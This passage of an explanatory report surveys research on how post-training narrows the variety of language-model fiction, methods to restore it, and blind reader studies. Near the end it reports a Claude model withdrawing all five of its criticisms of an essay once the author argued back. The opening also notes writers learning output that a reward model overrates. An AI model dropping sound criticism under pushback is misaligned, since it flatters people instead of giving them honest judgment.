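A developer can find out which pressure is stronger in a trained writer by scoring its stories with the reference model. If they are much more probable per token than the reference model's own stories, training has concentrated on the familiar. If they are much less probable, the writer has probably learned to produce something unusual that the reward model scores highly, and human readers should check whether they like it. The developer should score plot summaries and individual sentences separately, because a story with a very predictable plot and very elaborate sentences could look normal when both are scored together.

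## Finding where variety is lost, and restoring it

Scoring a fully trained model's stories with the reference model can show that training made them less varied, but not which stage did it. Some developers publish a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each stage of training, so researchers can give every checkpoint the same prompts and see when the stories become less varied.

Researchers could be looking for a loss of variety or a loss of originality. Variety is how much the texts in a collection differ from one another, while originality is how much a single text differs from what people have already written. A model could write twenty stories about a bear that are all different but clichéd, or write the same startling story twenty times. Most of the studies below measure variety. Some measure how predictable each text is, which is only a rough guide to originality because an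 unpredictable text may be incoherent.

### Two families of small models

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models. OLMo-2 has checkpoints after pretraining, SFT, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Zephyr has the first three. Each of the seven checkpoints wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts, such as "Write a very short story about the last phone call ever made". Eleven outputs were empty, leaving 1,389 stories.

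The researchers measured predictability by having another model assign each token in a story a probability p, given the tokens before it. The token's surprise is −ln(p), and a story's score is the average surprise over its tokens. If every token had a probability of 50%, the score would be 0.69. The scoring model also sees the prompt, because without it the first few tokens are very hard to predict, which makes short texts look more surprising than they are. One OLMo-2 output consisting of the word "Silence" scored 6.2 when the prompt was left out.

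Each story received two scores. The outside view is the story's surprise under the other family's base model. The family view is its surprise under the writer's fully trained relative minus its surprise under that relative's base model. A negative family view means that training has made this kind of story more predictable to models in that family.

| Stage that wrote the stories | OLMo-2, outside view | OLMo-2, family view | Zephyr, outside view | Zephyr, family view |
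|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.915 | +0.434 | 2.105 | +0.243 |
| SFT | 9.2% lower | −0.121 | 24.9% lower | −0.139 |
| DPO | 7.0% lower | −0.567 | 24.0% lower | −0.325 |
| Final reinforcement learning | 7.7% lower | −0.581 | no such stage | no such stage |

For Zephyr, a drop from 2.105 to 1.581 means that the typical probability of a token rose from about 12% to 21%. In the outside view, the whole drop happens at SFT, and DPO reverses a little of it. In the family view, the stories keep getting more familiar at DPO. Which stage seems to matter therefore depends on which model scores the stories.

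The family view is biased for the base and final models, because each helps to score its own stories and a model predicts its own writing easily. But neither of them wrote OLMo-2's SFT and DPO stories, and the score still falls from −0.121 for SFT to −0.567 for DPO. DPO seems to have added habits that are predictable to the trained family but not especially predictable to an outside model. A showy house style would produce this pattern, though the study doesn't test for one.

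### The same models as judges

If training also made a model favour predictable writing, using it as a judge would reward the loss of variety. To test this, Nik Khah and Bahreini had every checkpoint compare 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family. Base models can't follow instructions reliably, so the researchers measured the probability that each model gave to "A" or "B" as the next token, with the stories in both orders. They then estimated how strongly a judge favoured the more predictable story, adjusting for length.

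Training appears to have barely changed the judges' preference for predictable stories. When asked which of two stories was better, no trained judge favored the predictable one by even one percentage point more than its base model did, on the best estimate. That estimate is imprecise because it rests on only ten prompts, and the data are consistent with increases of up to 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differ most. Each pair also compared stories from two different training stages, so a preference for later-stage stories could hide a dislike of predictable ones, or the reverse.

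The researchers had first checked that the judges could tell a story from the same words in random order. Asked which text was "more creative", the two base models chose the intact story 95% and 88% of the time. OLMo-2's trained judges chose it 47–48% of the time, mostly because they answered "A" whichever order the texts came in. Zephyr's SFT judge chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. When the question was which text was "better", every checkpoint passed, with at least 88%. (The prompt contained a slip and asked for "the more better response". The two SFT judges also passed with the grammar corrected.)

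Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that Zephyr's SFT judge rates text as creative when it is unusual, and scrambled text is very unusual. This check needs only a few dozen stories, so it is worth running before using a small model to grade originality. Larger judges may do better. The study is also limited because its stories stopped at 220 tokens, some in mid-sentence, and no people rated them in the main experiment.

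### Which stage does the damage

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a larger OLMo model, with 32 billion parameters and the same four stages. They cut off human stories partway through and had each checkpoint write five continuations. Most of the stories came from *The New Yorker*, and the rest from writing workshops and StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish. The researchers compared the continuations with the human authors' own, using a network that turns a text's style into a list of numbers.

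Their results for *The New Yorker* also point to different stages:

| Stage | Style variety across different stories (human authors = 1) | Style variety among continuations of one opening (base model = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 6.03 | 1 |
| SFT | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| DPO | 0.49 | about 0.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.52 | about 0.4 |

SFT mostly removed differences between continuations of different stories, while DPO mostly removed differences between continuations of the same story. A user who asks for another version of a story would notice the loss from DPO more.

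The evidence about DPO is firmer than the evidence about SFT. The base model received the bare text of each story, while the later checkpoints received it inside a chat instruction, so comparing the base model with the SFT checkpoint mixes the effect of training with the effect of the format. Comparing the SFT and DPO checkpoints avoids this problem because both received the chat instruction. The base model's variety figure of 6.03 isn't a target, because writing with six times the variety of published authors is probably just erratic.

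Li and colleagues also looked inside individual continuations. Human authors stay on a subject for several sentences and then jump. The models moved in more even steps, and their unevenness was 8% below the human level after pretraining, 15% after SFT and 22% after DPO. The base model also wrote too many sentences expressing conflict (47%, against 20% for the human authors), and the final model wrote too few (7.5%). Emotionally neutral sentences rose from 13% to 45%, against 29% for the human authors. Li and colleagues conclude that the final model is further from human writing than the base model on each of these measures, but by their own figures it is closer on conflict and about equally far off on neutral sentences. No readers took part, so we don't know whether people find these stories flat.

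Other evidence points to preference training. Li and colleagues cite work by Sil Hamilton and David Mimno (2026) that traces the recurring names, settings and professions in machine-written stories to preference data, not pretraining text. But the stage at which most variety is lost seems to differ between models. *Where Does Output Diversity Collapse in Post-Training?* (Karouzos and colleagues, 2026) followed several models through their training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports that some of those models lost the most variety at SFT and others at DPO.

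Part of this disagreement comes from the measure, since both OLMo studies attribute the loss to different stages depending on how they score the same model. The training data probably explains much of the rest. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, fine-tuned copies of one model on sets of about 200,000 simple stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics. In another experiment, models trained on more of the general fine-tuning data from Tülu 3 wrote less varied stories. If the fine-tuning data is less varied than what the model learned in pretraining, learning it more thoroughly makes the model's writing less varied.

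Larger models can lose more variety during instruction tuning. Springer and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of up to 72 billion parameters. As model size increased, the base models' stories became more varied, while the tuned models' stories generally became less varied. This may be because a larger model can fit its fine-tuning data more closely.

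Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, found that the training method matters less than one might expect when the data is one-sided. They trained models to always favour the same side on questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one individualist and one collectivist. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning all made that side dominate the models' ordinary answers, and the models became worse at giving the other answer when a prompt explicitly asked for it. Often they could no longer recognise which answer matched the request, and some training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability.

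The experiment did not involve stories, and its training data was deliberately extreme. But if the same effect occurs in fiction, a model trained on too many tidy endings would produce less varied stories and would also have trouble writing an untidy ending when a user asked for one.

None of these studies can fully separate a model's effect from that of its data, because each model family has its own training data. In principle, though, the training stages affect variety differently. Ideally, SFT reproduces exactly the variety of its examples, so varied examples should lead to varied writing. Preference training amplifies small differences in reward even when the judgments are representative, as the solution to its training objective shows. A developer may therefore need a separate fix for each stage.

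Evidence suggests that each repair below increases variety across outputs, though for some repairs the evidence comes from outputs other than stories. None has been shown to make an individual story more original.

### Fine-tuning on varied human answers

Skobelev and colleagues tested the simplest repair, fine-tuning on answers with the variety the developer wants. They measured the probability that two answers to the same prompt match, and divided the model's probability by the human one. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means it varies too much.

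They fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the four started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough examples all of them came close to 1. They repeated the test with solutions to programming problems, scoring how similar two programs were. Those ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1 from both sides.

They also prove that the difference between the model's matching probability and the human one can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between human answers and the model's. This guarantee is useful for short survey answers but of little use for stories, because the divergence adds up over tokens. An average of 0.01 per token comes to 5 over a 500-token story. The limit is then the square root of 5, or about 2.2, but two probabilities can never differ by more than 1 anyway.

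For fiction, the obvious approach is to collect many human stories for each prompt, as r/WritingPrompts does. It is unknown how much this would lower quality. A model that matched the full range of stories on the site would also write bad ones, and later preference training could reduce its variety again.

### Choosing the subject before writing

Springer and colleagues try to keep the range of subjects from pretraining and change only how the model writes about them. A language model labels passages of the pretraining text with tags such as "LOCATION: Baghdad" or "TOPIC: family relationships", and the new model learns to write tags before the text they describe. During SFT, the example answers also have tags, but the developers switch off learning on almost all of the tags, so the model learns how to answer given a set of tags without learning which tags to prefer. When a user asks for a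 story, the model writes tags and then the story, but the user sees only the story.

To measure variety, they had a language model label each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other attributes, then calculated how widely the labels were spread. A model with 2.5 billion parameters scored 8.56 before fine-tuning, 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 with the tags:

share of the lost variety recovered = (8.30 − 6.88) / (8.56 − 6.88) ≈ 85%

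This is the figure the paper reports, the best of three. The same calculation gives about 56% for the 1-billion-parameter model and 73% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

The average score on general knowledge and reasoning tests stayed within 1.5 points of ordinary SFT's at every size. A model judge also found the stories more varied and similar in quality, but no people graded them. One printed example is a fairy tale that begins with a soaring crime rate, a decline in the medical field, and humans who "became less relatable to one another". It is different from the ordinary model's story, which has a girl called Alice with a heart "as vast as the ocean", but it isn't much better.

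The main drawback is that the tags must be present from the start of training, so anyone who starts from an existing model can't use the full method. When the researchers added the tags only at SFT, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06 instead of 7.67.

### Choosing preference pairs for rarity

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes only which pairs DPO learns from. Developers who make their own pairs usually have the model write many answers, score them with a reward model, and use the best as the preferred answer and the worst as the rejected one. This method instead uses the most unusual of the high-scoring answers as the preferred one and the most ordinary of the low-scoring answers as the rejected one.

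The four stories from earlier scored 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. The developer chooses how much of the score range counts as good or weak. At 40%, which is 0.2 here, the first two stories are good and the last two are weak. If the second story is more unusual than the first, it becomes the preferred text even though the first scored higher. "Unusual" can mean that the model gives the text a low probability, that its words are rare among the other answers, or that a model judge picks it out.

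The paper reports a 74.6% increase in "story diversity" over ordinary DPO, at a cost of 6.4% in the reward model's score. But the model in that test wasn't writing stories. It was listing five words that could appear in a story with a given title. The researchers then gave the lists to an unmodified Llama 3.1, which wrote a one-paragraph story from each:

| Source of the five words | Different words across 16 stories | Reward model's score |
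|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama 3.1 | 766 | 0.1609 |
| Ordinary DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| Diverse Preference Optimization, 30% range | 814 | 0.1600 |
| Diverse Preference Optimization, 50% range | 921 | 0.1528 |

At the 30% setting, the stories have 15% more vocabulary than with DPO, and about 6% more than with no preference training. At 50%, the gain over DPO is 30%, but the score falls below that of the model without preference training. No readers judged the stories.

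### Splitting the KL penalty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, changed the training objective itself. The KL penalty combines two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = cross-entropy − entropy

Entropy measures how widely the writer spreads its probability over different texts. The cross-entropy is high when the writer produces texts that the reference model finds unlikely. The ordinary objective gives both the same weight, β. The new method, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy its own weight α:

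average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

The best possible writer then becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y) / α)

If α equals β, this is the ordinary solution. A larger α reduces the sharpening. In the earlier two-story example, with a reward gap of 0.3 and β at 0.1, the split changes like this:

| α | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary penalty) | 95% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 18% |
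| 0.3 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 57% | 43% |

With α = 1, the writer produces story A about as often as readers prefer it.

The formula also explains the drawback. When α is larger than β, the reference model's probabilities flatten as well. If α is twice β, a text that was 10,000 times less likely than another under the reference model becomes only 100 times less likely, before accounting for rewards. Some of those unlikely texts are fresh, but many are bad.

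Slocum and colleagues compared their method with raising the temperature, the usual way to get more varied text from a finished model. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities at each token separately, so one unlucky choice can ruin a sentence. They trained Mistral-7B on chatbot conversations and measured three kinds of variety against three kinds of quality. Their method gave a better trade-off than raising the temperature in all nine combinations, and a better trade-off than DPO with more careful sampling methods in six. Quality still fell at high settings, but the text rarely turned into nonsense.

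Stories appear only as an illustration. When prompted for two sentences about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, its stories contained non-words and scraps of computer code, while the new method varied the names with much less garbled text. However, in one of the new method's stories, a doctor at her unconscious sister's bedside is suddenly preoccupied with an estranged brother.

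Dierking and colleagues propose more direct control. The developer decides how often each perspective should appear, and training raises the reward while staying near that mix. For fiction, a developer could ask for a third of the endings to be unhappy. They tested the method on questions about values, not on stories.

### Training numbered roles to differ

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, which adds a reward for answers that differ from each other. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, with instructions from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The roles have no description, so the model has to find its own way to make them differ.

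Each answer gets a quality reward from a reward model. If its quality score is above a threshold, it also gets a variety reward, based on how far its meaning is from the nearest of the other five answers. The threshold is based on five answers that the original model gave to the same prompt. Without it, the model could earn the variety reward with irrelevant or malformed answers. Training also penalizes excessive length and switching language, which is another easy way to make an answer look different. After training, a user who wants a single ordinary answer leaves out the role.

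The title comes from a test in which the trained model answered "Name a shade of blue" 100 times and gave 40 different shades, compared with about 18 before training. On NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended prompts, the cost varied a great deal:

| Starting model | Variety before and after | Quality before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, answering directly | 0.22 → 0.47 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 0.26 → 0.80 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
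| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31 → 0.39 | 4.80 → 6.17 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.41 → 0.52 | 4.14 → 2.70 |

Variety rose for all four models, but quality rose for two and fell sharply for the other two. The paper's claim to beat every alternative on both variety and quality comes from a different comparison, in which "quality" means accuracy on general tests such as school mathematics. Those tests show that the model hasn't forgotten other skills, but they don't measure writing.

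One printed example shows that measured variety can be narrow. When asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of the best, the original model produced *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles produced six different books, but four had "Night" or "Midnight" in the title (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*).

### Asking for several answers at once

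Users who can't retrain a model can change the request. Zhang and colleagues proposed a method called verbalized sampling as a remedy for typicality bias. The user asks for, say, five stories about a bear with the probability of each, then picks one at random. If the user asks for only one story, a trained model's most likely reply may always feature the same bear. Asking for five encourages variety because a list of nearly identical stories would be a poor reply. Zhang and colleagues reported that the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in creative writing as ordinary requests did.

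The probabilities may not be necessary, since a comparison from April 2026 found that verbalized sampling does no better than asking for many answers at once. Springer and colleagues also asked for several stories in one reply, with an instruction to make them different. This raised variety more than the other prompts they tested, but the stories were still less varied than the base model's. Because the stories have to share the length of one reply, the method suits openings and premises better than long fiction.

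### Making a single story less predictable

More variety gives a user more to choose from, but all the choices may still be ordinary. In a follow-up, Nik Khah and Bahreini tried three methods of getting less predictable individual stories from the final Zephyr model. They used an outside model to measure how surprising the stories were.

First, they asked the model for a story to which it would assign a probability of under 10%. The resulting stories were longer than ordinary ones but no less predictable. The model wrote about apocalypses, last calls and hidden rooms, which may be what another model would predict for an unusual story.

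Then they raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3, which made the story more surprising in 19 of 20 pairs. The two researchers scored the stories in four of those pairs from 1 to 5 for being coherent, complete and on topic, without knowing which story was which. The stories written at 1.0 all got 5, and those written at 1.3 got 2, 3, 4 and 4. In the story that got 2, a map shows a river, the next line says that the river "hasn't existed for centuries", and a character asks how it can be missing from the map.

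Finally, they generated ordinary stories and picked out pairs that happened to differ in predictability. For each of four prompts, they rated the pair that differed most, since any harm to quality should be easiest to see there. The less predictable stories scored 4.5, 4, 2 and 1. One of the failures describes a clock as a neon display in one sentence and a metal ball in the next.

Two people jointly scored eight pairs, so we can't tell from these scores how often unpredictable stories fail. But the scores show why a developer shouldn't reward surprise directly. The raters judged the story that scored 4.5 better and more creative than its partner, and a surprise score alone wouldn't have distinguished it from the story with the clock.

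## Testing the finished writer on readers

Because of over-optimisation, a high average reward at the end of training is weak evidence that readers will like the stories. Scores can mislead even when a developer uses them only to choose among finished stories.

A reward model's score for a story can be treated as the story's real quality plus an error. If quality and error are independent and follow the same bell curve, stories that score two points above the mean are, on average, only one point better than the mean, and the other point is error. A developer who picks stories for their high scores therefore tends to pick stories that the reward model overrates, and scoring them again with the same model repeats the same errors.

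Reward models also seem to be less reliable where tastes differ. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human judgments of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. Reward models and model judges matched people's ratings less well when the answers were similar in overall quality but divided the annotators. Much good fiction probably divides readers too, which is another reason to test a model's fiction on independent readers.

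### What a fair test needs

The readers shouldn't know who wrote each text. In 2026, Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues at Villanova University asked adults to each rate one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. Each story had a label naming its author, but some labels were false. According to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, the ChatGPT stories got higher ratings for quality and absorption, but a "human" label also raised a story's ratings, whoever had written it. If all the labels had been true, they would have reduced the ChatGPT stories' lead.

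Labels don't always matter this much. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers gave short stories an average rating of 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label. Differences of this size could easily be chance, but the experiment seems to have had only about 250 readers, so it could have missed a modest effect. Hiding the author takes little effort, and a developer can't know in advance how a particular group will react to a label.

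The human texts should be of a known standard. The Ukrainian site 24tv.ua's *Не такі вже й помиї* reports that the human stories in the Villanova study were by professional authors writing for prestigious literary magazines. That is a high standard, but there were only three stories, so one unusually difficult story could have lowered the human average a good deal. Having many raters doesn't remove that risk, and LiFO's *Έρευνα*, a Greek account of the study, puts their number at 1,682. We can be fairly confident about how readers rated these six stories, but much less so about how they would rate ChatGPT and human authors in general.

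Testers now also have to check that people wrote the human texts. Digital Trends reported that readers accused three of the five winners of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. A detector also flagged the stories, but the publisher's check was inconclusive. Stories from before ChatGPT avoid this doubt, though the model may have been trained on them. The safest option is to commission new work from writers the developer trusts.

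Readers should judge whole works as well as excerpts, because a model that writes a good paragraph may still not be able to end a story. In the longest test here, *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026), 15 avid readers compared professional and AI translations of 8,000-word excerpts, about 30 book pages each. They preferred the human versions, although they struggled to identify the AI ones. A translator starts with a finished plot and characters, so a model writing original fiction of the same length would have more ways to fail.

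A test should also report results for experts and general readers separately, since an average of the two describes neither group. It should include many stories from the same writer, because some faults bother readers only after they have read several.

### Prompting a model and training it on an author

The most informative test so far is the reader study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, which compared how well writers from MFA programmes and language models could imitate 50 well-known authors. Both groups worked from the same brief, which contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the excerpt. The human writers earned $75 per excerpt and had no deadline. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the brief as a prompt.

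The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into passages of 250–650 words and had the ordinary GPT-4o describe what happens in each passage. Each copy then learned to write its author's original passages from the descriptions. They kept the passages used in the test out of this training.

Readers judged each pair of excerpts blind. The paper reports the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread here. Each one divides the odds of readers choosing the AI text by the odds of their choosing the human text. With only two options, that squares the ordinary odds:

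odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

Here p is the chance that a reader chooses the AI text. The experts' odds ratio of 0.13 for writing quality therefore means that they favoured the human excerpts by a little less than 3 to 1. It is easier to compare the results as percentages:

| Readers and question | Chose the prompted model | Chose the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| MFA writers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
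| MFA writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |

(The figures for prompted models come from converting the odds ratios. The others are the paper's own estimates.) *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a companion paper, gives more lopsided figures for the experts. They preferred the human text 82.7% of the time against prompted models, and the AI text 62% of the time once the models were fine-tuned. The paper probably counts the majority verdict of the three experts who judged each pair, which exaggerates a preference in either direction.

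Fine-tuning also removed most signs of machine writing. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The MFA writers had tended to reject the prompted excerpts that Pangram scored as most machine-like, while the general readers didn't mind them. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between Pangram's scores and the MFA writers' rejections before fine-tuning, and almost none of it afterwards. So the MFA writers probably changed their verdict partly because the usual signs of machine writing were gone.

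With both groups of readers pooled, the fine-tuned model did better than the human imitators on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, and its lead was statistically significant for 21. Having more of an author's work to train on made no visible difference. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, while the MFA writers would charge $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 doesn't include the editing needed to turn the output into a book.

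A developer who imitates an author this way doesn't need a new reward model. The author and their editors have already chosen every sentence, and the model learns from the result. No rater compares drafts at this stage, so nobody can reward the more familiar one, and there is no reward for optimisation to exaggerate. (GPT-4o had already been through preference training, so other people's preferences did shape the starting model.)

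Readers were judging prose much more than invention, because the brief specified what happened in each excerpt. Each fine-tuned model contributed only one excerpt, which readers compared with three human ones, so the whole fine-tuning result rests on 30 AI texts. We don't know whether a reader would tire of the same model after ten excerpts. Chakrabarty and colleagues also argue that training a model on one author's copyrighted books to emulate that author should not count as fair use under American law.

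### Newer tests, and two poems

The three models in that study are now old, and newer blind tests are less thorough. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI ones, close to the 57% for general readers in their own study. But people chose to take the quiz and may have been unusually interested in AI.

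In follow-up experiments at Villanova, 905 people each read a human story and an AI story on the same theme and guessed which was which. LiFO reports that about 40% were right in one experiment and 52% in the other. Wide reading didn't help much, but experience with AI systems helped a little. LiFO suggests that people may like the AI stories because they are easier to read, which would fit what general readers have said in other studies. News reports identify the AI writer only as "ChatGPT", so the experiments may not have tested a 2026 model.

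*Human versus artificial creativity* (Holyoak, 2025) illustrates the expert view with a small comparison of two poems. Holyoak, a psychologist and published poet whose house had burned down that year, spent three and a half months on an 18-line poem about searching through the ashes of memory. He then gave GPT-5 the line from a television series that had inspired him, and it produced 18 lines of rhymed couplets within seconds. Two expert poets read both poems without being told who wrote which. Both identified the AI poem, and one called it "a closed system of platitudes".

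The comparison had only one poem on each side, so it is very weak evidence about poetry by people or models in general. Holyoak designed it and wrote one of the poems, and he asked GPT-5 for a single attempt. A fairer version would use many poets and prompts, and let an editor choose the best of several GPT-5 drafts.

### Plots that resemble one another

None of these tests shows what a model's stories have in common. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,272 published short stories with versions written by five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The 61,608 stories averaged about 4,750 words.

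The researchers had GPT-5.1 summarise a sample of the stories in a standard form, compare the versions written to the same premise, and propose questions that would distinguish them. This produced 304 features, such as how often a story jumps in time. Gemini 3 Flash then answered every question for every story. In a check of 240 answers, the model's answers agreed well with people's (a kappa of .84).

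Using the 257 features that don't concern style, a simple classifier separated human from AI stories with a score of 93.2% on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to both groups. Some of the differences were large:

| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Emotion shown mainly through bodily sensations | 81% | 38% |
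| A morally ambivalent protagonist | 38% | 59% |

The human version had the most unusual combination of features 57.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. When Russell and colleagues had Gemini remove clichés and purple prose from 278 of its own stories, the classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. Training on one author's passages mainly teaches a model prose style, so its plots might remain just as recognisable, but nobody seems to have tested this.

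The comparison probably makes the human stories look somewhat more unusual than they are. The models worked from premises that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote by summarising the human stories, so a subplot or flashback that the summary left out could appear only in the human version. The human stories also come from anthologies with many authors, while each set of model stories comes from a single model. One human author's collected stories would look narrower too. Unusual stories aren't necessarily better, and no readers took part in the comparison. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) partly addresses these problems by trying to separate the features a prompt suggests from those the writer chose.

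### Rivers of time

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues asked each model to answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of model-request pairs. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by companies on different continents, both began an advertisement with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

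*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these numbers need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues had given the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is naturally close to zero, and they now describe that figure only as a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues instead paired answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and between 20% and 32% of those pairs also had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but less than the first comparison suggests.

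Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of answers, one calling time a river and the other a weaver. Using data from Jiang's team, Schaeffer and colleagues found the river in 90.2% of answers and weaving in 3.3%. This corrects the earlier description but doesn't make the models look more inventive. They also found that answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried.

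Neither team collected human answers to the same requests. Plenty of people would probably call time a river too, and without knowing how many, we can't say how much of the repetition is specific to models.

### A hundred characters called Elara

Names are easier to count. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages. They measured repetition as the probability that two randomly chosen characters share a name:

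repetition = sum of c × (c − 1) over all names / (N × (N − 1))

Here c is the number of characters with a given name and N is the total number of characters. If four characters out of ten are called Elara and the rest have unique names, the result is 12/90, or about 13%. The models averaged 7.3%, and Elara and Elias were among the most common names.

Banning each model's 20 most frequent names mostly shifted the problem to other names. One model, Gemma 3, started calling characters Hemlock, and the share of English names that appear in American birth records fell from 52% to 20%. The researchers' own method worked better. The model writes a story with blanks for the names and proposes five sets of names to fill them. A program then gives priority to a set whose names haven't come up too often. The strictest version reduced repetition to 0.4%.

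Because the method directly optimises this measure, the researchers also ran a blind test with three readers, including the first author. Readers found the new names more natural in six of the eight comparisons with a clear winner, but they found the original stories more creative in seven of ten. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from chance, so the 95% improvement in the score produced no clear improvement that readers noticed.

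The repetition may still do harm, because readers notice it only across many stories, as they do with striking images. To test this, a developer could give each reader ten stories from the model and ten by different people, all written to the same prompts, and ask which set they would rather keep reading. Readers could still compare individual stories in a separate test. The model might win most of those comparisons but lose when readers compare sets, which would matter to anyone who planned to use it every day.

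### What the shortfall means

Lambert's Interconnects essay attributes mediocre AI prose to training priorities. He points out that good writing often takes longer to read, and that companies often pay the people who create training data per item, which discourages them from spending time on rich writing. Companies also aim for the average user, which suppresses quirks, and they train models not to express strong opinions. He thinks a model could become a great writer if a company rebuilt the later stages of training around a strong voice, but he didn't expect models to come close to the best human writers within a few years.

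The reader studies partly support Lambert. Fine-tuning an existing model reversed the experts' verdict, so GPT-4o's weakness in short passages came from its training rather than a fixed inability. The fine-tuning cost about $81, much less than rebuilding the training process. But each model imitated a living author's voice, and StoryScope suggests that problems with plot would remain. Lambert is probably also right about the market. If general readers already prefer the prose of prompted models, a company has little commercial reason to satisfy the experts.

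*Why AI Will Never Have Good Taste*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, makes the stronger claim that commerce will keep AI from ever having good taste, though AI is not inherently incapable of it. The essay argues that taste consists mostly of finding things intolerable. Tolstoy, for example, found Shakespeare repellent and tedious, and Nabokov dismissed Hemingway's novels as "books for boys". A company that wants everyone as a customer can't sell a product that disparages what most of them love. The author also sent the essay to a recent Claude model, Fable 5.2, which found five flaws but withdrew all five criticisms as soon as he argued back.

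That exchange is evidence that the model is agreeable in conversation. It is weaker evidence about the model's fiction, because writers exercise taste largely by rejecting their own drafts, and an agreeable model could still do that. The fine-tuned models also weaken the commercial argument. Each one avoids nearly every style except one author's, and both groups of readers preferred the results to human imitations. A company could offer different customers different specialized models instead of one model for everybody. The essay's author could fairly reply that the taste still belongs to the novelists, since the models only learned to reproduce it.

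Celine Nguyen opens *Why We Like Things* (*Asterisk*, August 2026) with a woman she loved in her twenties, who always seemed to know the right diner or art opening. Nguyen first thought this taste was automatic, but later recognised it as an art that involved seeming not to care. Fitzgerald (2026), recommending the essay on Longreads under the same title, says that it considers the "seemingly irrelevant, unimportant" inputs behind our judgments. He quotes a passage in which Nguyen notes that Anthropic's models have "read" at least 482,460 books. But she enjoys none of Claude Opus 4.8's stories more than those of Lydia Davis or Jessi Jezewska Stevens, who have almost certainly read far fewer.

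The reader studies don't contradict Nguyen, though her enjoyment of writers she already admires isn't a blind test. Davis is one of the 30 authors whose books Chakrabarty and colleagues used for fine-tuning, but readers compared the resulting imitation with imitations by MFA writers, not with Davis's own work. The results also fit Nguyen's view that the quantity of reading isn't what matters most, at least in the narrow sense that models trained on longer bodies of work did no better.

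No blind test could settle Holyoak's objection. He compares art to a footprint, which is a fake if no foot made it, however convincing it looks. On this view, a poem's worth depends partly on whether it came from someone's experience, which a blind test deliberately hides. In the Villanova study, readers gave higher ratings to stories labelled "human", which suggests that some of them agree with him.

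### Decisions for editors and users

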